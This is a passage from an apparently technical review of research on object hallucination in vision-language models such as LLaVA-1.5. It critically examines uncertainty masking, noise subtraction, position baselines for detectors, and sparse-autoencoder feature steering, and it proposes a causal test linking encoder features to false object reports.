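
Even a very weak predictor can produce a significant correlation of this kind. Suppose five equal groups of images have false objects in 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44% of their captions (invented numbers). The rank correlation between group order and the share of captions with a false object is perfect, with a p-value of about 0.02, but using the group to predict whether a particular caption contains a false object gives an AUROC of only 52%.

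Dropout is slow, since it takes about 1,000 passes per image. Seo and colleagues replaced it with an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible change δ to the pixels that they optimised over 100 steps to disturb the encoder as much as possible:

δ* = argmax ‖E(v + δ) − E(v)‖², with δ no larger than a small limit ε

At each step, projected gradient descent changes the pixels in the direction that moves the encoder's features furthest, then reduces the change if it exceeds the limit. Tokens whose features change a lot in the early layers count as uncertain. Seo and colleagues report that this method is about five times faster than dropout and marks similar parts of the image.

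The theoretical argument for the shortcut shows only that a token's movement gives an upper bound on its entropy. It assumes that the movement is small, which is why the shortcut uses the early layers. A token that hardly moves therefore can't be very uncertain, but one that moves a lot might still be reliable. Evidence that large movement indicates uncertainty has to come from the comparison with dropout.

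The team also used the uncertainty scores to mask tokens out of attention in the encoder's middle layers, leaving the language model unchanged. Both CHAIR scores fell, and a paired test across images was significant at the 0.05 level. They tested the method on three vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Shikra-7B, with five ways of generating text.

This is good evidence that the encoder contributes to false objects in captions of ordinary photographs. The perturbation is used only to find the fragile tokens, and the caption describes the original image, so this isn't evidence about distorted photographs. The method doesn't involve concept features either. A token can be fragile without representing a boat, and the mask removes the whole token rather than a particular concept.

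The correlation could also partly reflect how crowded a picture is. If each object mention has an 8% chance of being false, a caption with four objects has a 28% chance of at least one false object, and a caption with eight has a 49% chance. Uncertain tokens may also be more common in crowded scenes. Comparing images with equally long captions would test this and show whether the score is useful as a warning.

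In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also mask uncertain image tokens, but they measure uncertainty by projecting each token onto the language model's text space. Their measure therefore depends on both the encoder and how the language model interprets the tokens.

### Cars and chairs in static

The closest counterpart to the Mila noise experiment is in *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which gave LLaVA-1.5 random noise instead of photographs and asked it the questions from POPE's random set. The noise contained no objects, so every "yes" was wrong, and the model often reported cars, chairs and tables. *SHIELD* attributes these errors to the encoder, arguing that it represents objects common in its training data whatever the input.

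The result fits that account, but other explanations are possible. The language model might answer yes about cars because cars are common in text and in its own training examples. The published chart also shows the number of false answers per object, not the rate. COCO, the photograph collection behind the questions, contains many cars, chairs and tables, so POPE probably asks about them more often than about zebras. An object with 100 questions and a 20% error rate would have more false answers (20) than one with 10 questions and a 90% error rate (9).

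Huang and colleagues then used the noise to correct the tokens of real photographs. They averaged the encoder's output for 32 noise images and subtracted the average:

E(v) − (1/32) Σ E(nᵢ)

If E(nᵢ) encodes a car that isn't in the noise image, subtracting E(nᵢ) should remove it. False reports of common objects on meaningless input did fall sharply. But when the input is another noise image, the subtraction also cancels a large part of the encoder's output, so the language model may have stopped reporting cars because it received a much weaker signal overall.

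Photographs are a better test of the subtraction. SHIELD applies it after two other corrections. One strengthens tokens that match a first draft of the caption, and the other compares the model's predictions with those for an adversarially altered image. Adding the subtraction to these two corrections lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 from 40.4% to 36.6% on 500 images. The difference is 19 captions, which is little more than one standard error if the two sets of captions are treated as independent. Subtracting the average output for ordinary photographs would be a useful control, because subtracting any average also removes constant components that have nothing to do with cars.

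All three corrections together brought CHAIR-S down from 48.8% to 36.6%, a much clearer result. On POPE, accuracy rose in every set, but the separation into two kinds of error gives a different picture:

| POPE set | Present objects missed, before | After | Absent objects reported, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 27% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Popular | 27% | 11% | 9% | 14% |
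| Adversarial | 27% | 11% | 15% | 24% |

The share of missed objects is the same in all three sets because only the absent objects differ between them. With SHIELD, LLaVA-1.5 misses far fewer objects, which explains its higher accuracy, but it also answers yes for more absent objects in the two harder sets. By the literal definition of object hallucination, SHIELD therefore made the model worse on these questions, although it improved the model's captions.

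Huang and colleagues also report a link between activations and errors on intact photographs. For each image, they divided the length of the longest visual token by the average length. LLaVA-1.5 answered a larger share of POPE questions wrongly as this ratio grew. This is again a trend across groups of images, so it doesn't show how well the ratio would work as a detector. Unlike L0, the ratio needs no SAE, so it would be an easy baseline for methods that predict these errors from concept features.

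### A baseline that ignores the picture

Detectors for object hallucination do much better than chance when they can use the language model's internal signals, but so does a score with no access to the model at all. Chen and colleagues, working at Princeton, took 5,000 COCO photographs and measured how well different scores identify the false objects in captions. The simplest is the object's position in the caption, counted in tokens from the start. Their AUROCs are in percent:

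| Score | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3VL-8B | Average of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improbability of the word | 72.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| How well the image patches predict the word | 74.8 | 69.1 | 76.2 |
| Similarity of the word to the patches and prompt | 82.8 | 64.7 | 79.5 |
| Attention from the word to the image | 81.4 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Attention from the word to earlier words | 83.4 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
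| Position of the word | 83.2 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| Position divided by caption length | 84.6 | 74.2 | 80.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, an object's relative position in the caption predicts whether it is false better than every detector tested. False objects tend to come late, perhaps because captions begin with large, obvious things and then move on to small ones that are harder to recognise.

To test whether the detectors themselves depend on position, the team compared two edits to the sentences before an object. Deleting them moves the object closer to the start, while replacing them with neutral filler removes their content but roughly keeps the object's position. Position alone accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in the two attention scores. These scores also hardly got worse when the team replaced the photograph with a grey image. Both fell to near chance when the prompt asked LLaVA-1.5-13B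 to describe the smallest and least obvious things first.

When hallucinations were sorted by source, detectors that use internal signals clearly beat those that use only output probabilities on language-based hallucinations, but had no consistent advantage on image-sensitive ones. Errors that start in the encoder should mostly be image-sensitive, so a detector's high scores on ordinary captions are weak evidence of how well it would find them.

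An encoder-based score can't depend directly on a word's position, because the encoder finishes before the language model writes the first word. It can still benefit from anything that makes captions longer, such as a crowded scene, so position is a sensible baseline for it too. The signals seem to complement each other, since combining position with all seven detectors raised the AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-13B to 89%, six points above position alone. Adding encoder features to that combination and evaluating it on the image-sensitive hallucinations would test whether those features contribute anything new.

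### Steering after the encoder

SAVE reduces object hallucination by steering with SAE features, but the features lie in the language model, not in the vision transformer. Park and colleagues used SAEs for five layers of the language model in LLaVA-1.6. They asked the model 10,000 questions about whether an object was present, half of them about real objects and half about plausible absent ones suggested by GPT-3.5. For each feature j they computed

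s_j = (share of correct answers with j active) − (share of wrong answers with j active)

Park and colleagues named the feature with the highest score the "visual understanding" feature and the one with the lowest the "hallucinated" feature. The first feature's activation separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 93%, and the second's did so with an AUROC of 82%. These figures may be too high if they come from the same questions that Park and colleagues used to choose the features. The name "hallucinated" is imprecise, since the wrong answers include cases where the model said that an object in the image was absent.

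To steer, they added the chosen feature's direction to the residual stream while the model captioned 500 COCO photographs:

| Direction added | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 7.9% |
| Random features (average of five) | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| "Visual understanding" feature | 21.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hallucinated" feature | 38.0% | 11.3% |

This experiment included the random control that the Gemma experiment lacked, and steering in the two directions had opposite effects. The improvement was 49 captions out of 500, too many to plausibly be due to chance alone. It also doesn't seem to come from the captions mentioning fewer objects, because both measures fell by nearly a third.

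Qwen2-VL-7B may be different, because part of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. Its CHAIR-S halved from 40.0% to 20.2%, but its CHAIR-I fell only from 7.2% to 5.9%. If faulty captions still contained the same number of false objects on average, the total number of objects mentioned must have fallen by about 38%.

On POPE, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose only slightly, from 92.19% to 92.61% on the random set, from 89.73% to 89.77% on the popular set and from 85.90% to 86.37% on the adversarial set. Each set has about 3,000 questions, so the gain on the popular set amounts to one question. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the adversarial set fell from 86.70% to 85.17%.

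It is also unclear what the successful feature represents. Steering with the top three or five features instead of the top one nearly eliminated the benefit (CHAIR-S of 30.2% and 30.6%), which is odd if they all represent visual understanding. Steering increased the model's attention to the image and reduced its attention to the question, so the feature may act as a general control over how much the language model relies on the image. *NeuronEye* (2026) points out that SAVE and a similar method, SSL, choose their features in advance and apply the same ones to every question. SAVE therefore provides no evidence that boat features, in the encoder or elsewhere, cause models to describe boats that aren't there.

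### Noise, features and answers in one model

Noise in images makes these models less accurate. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) found that LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores dropped as images became noisier. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) compares several kinds of image damage on a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained to resist hallucination. Gaussian noise and hiding 30% or 60% of the patches increased hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark with both captions and questions, while rotation and cropping did less harm. These tests compare the models' answers rather than their encoder features.

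*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) measures internal uncertainty by converting each image token at the language model's last layer into a distribution over words and averaging the entropies. It reports that entropy increases when images are perturbed. But the measurement is taken after the language model has processed the tokens, so it can't show what happened in the vision transformer.

One study varies the damage, records SAE features inside the encoder and scores the answers in the same model. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, trained a top-k SAE with about 65,000 features on the output of LLaVA-1.5's visual encoder for ImageNet pictures. They then added increasing noise to COCO photographs, asked the questions from POPE's random set, and measured how many of the K strongest features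 changed:

Δ = 1 − (number of features in both top-K lists) / K

Δ is 25% if 15 of the 20 strongest features on a clean photograph are still among the 20 strongest after noise is added. Both Δ and the error rate rose as the noise increased. Ten features that were among the 20 strongest on every image stayed largely stable, while the features specific to each image changed a lot.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that disruption of the image-specific features drives hallucination. The parallel trends are weak evidence for this, because noise could separately cause both the disruption and the hallucination. The typos in the Llama test raise the same problem. The contrast with the ten stable features adds little support, because swapping one clean photograph for another would also change the image-specific features and leave those ten in place.

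Their intervention is more informative. They set groups of features to zero and measured accuracy and F1 again. Splitting the errors as before, and assuming that these figures also come from the random set, gives this:

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.6% | 13% | 18% |
| Active on every image | 84.7% | 13% | 18% |
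| Image-specific | 63.1% | 50% | 24% |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.3% | 13% | 18% |

The image-specific features clearly matter for the answers. The random features are a weak control because they are less active, but the ten features that are always active are strong, and removing them did not make the answers worse. However, most of the new errors are missed objects. Without its image-specific features, LLaVA-1.5 misses half of the objects present, while false reports rise by only about a third.

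Noise may work in a similar way. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, adding noise to a picture of a camera gradually weakened the camera features, and the descriptions became vaguer until they left out the camera. This is nearly the opposite of the Mila group's account, in which a damaged image activates extra concepts that the model then treats as real. So a drop in POPE scores under noise shouldn't count as hallucination until someone has separated the false yeses from the false noes.

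The clearest case of a surplus concept comes from an undamaged photograph of sheep, in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a dog. A dog-related feature was active in the encoder alongside the sheep features, and suppressing it corrected the answer. This result would be expected if the feature caused the false statement, but it is a single selected example, and suppressing a dog feature would presumably also make the model overlook real dogs. In another example from the same paper, suppressing a "shirt" feature keeps shirts out of the description.

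Lyu and colleagues come closest to showing how distortion leads, through an encoder feature, to a false statement, but they show the parts of this process on different images. In the noise experiment they report errors on distorted images without identifying the features responsible, while the sheep example, where they do identify a responsible feature, involves no distortion. Seo and colleagues show that changing the encoder can reduce false mentions, but only for intact photographs and without naming any concepts.

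Existing tools would be enough to test whether noise makes LLaVA-1.5 report absent dogs by raising the dog feature in its vision encoder. A researcher could add the same amount of noise to many photographs without dogs and collect the cases where the model reports a dog only after the noise is added. If the rise in the dog feature causes these errors, it should be larger in these cases than in noisy photographs where the answer stayed correct. Returning the feature to its level on the clean photograph should then remove the false dog more often than doing the same to another feature that changed by a similar amount.
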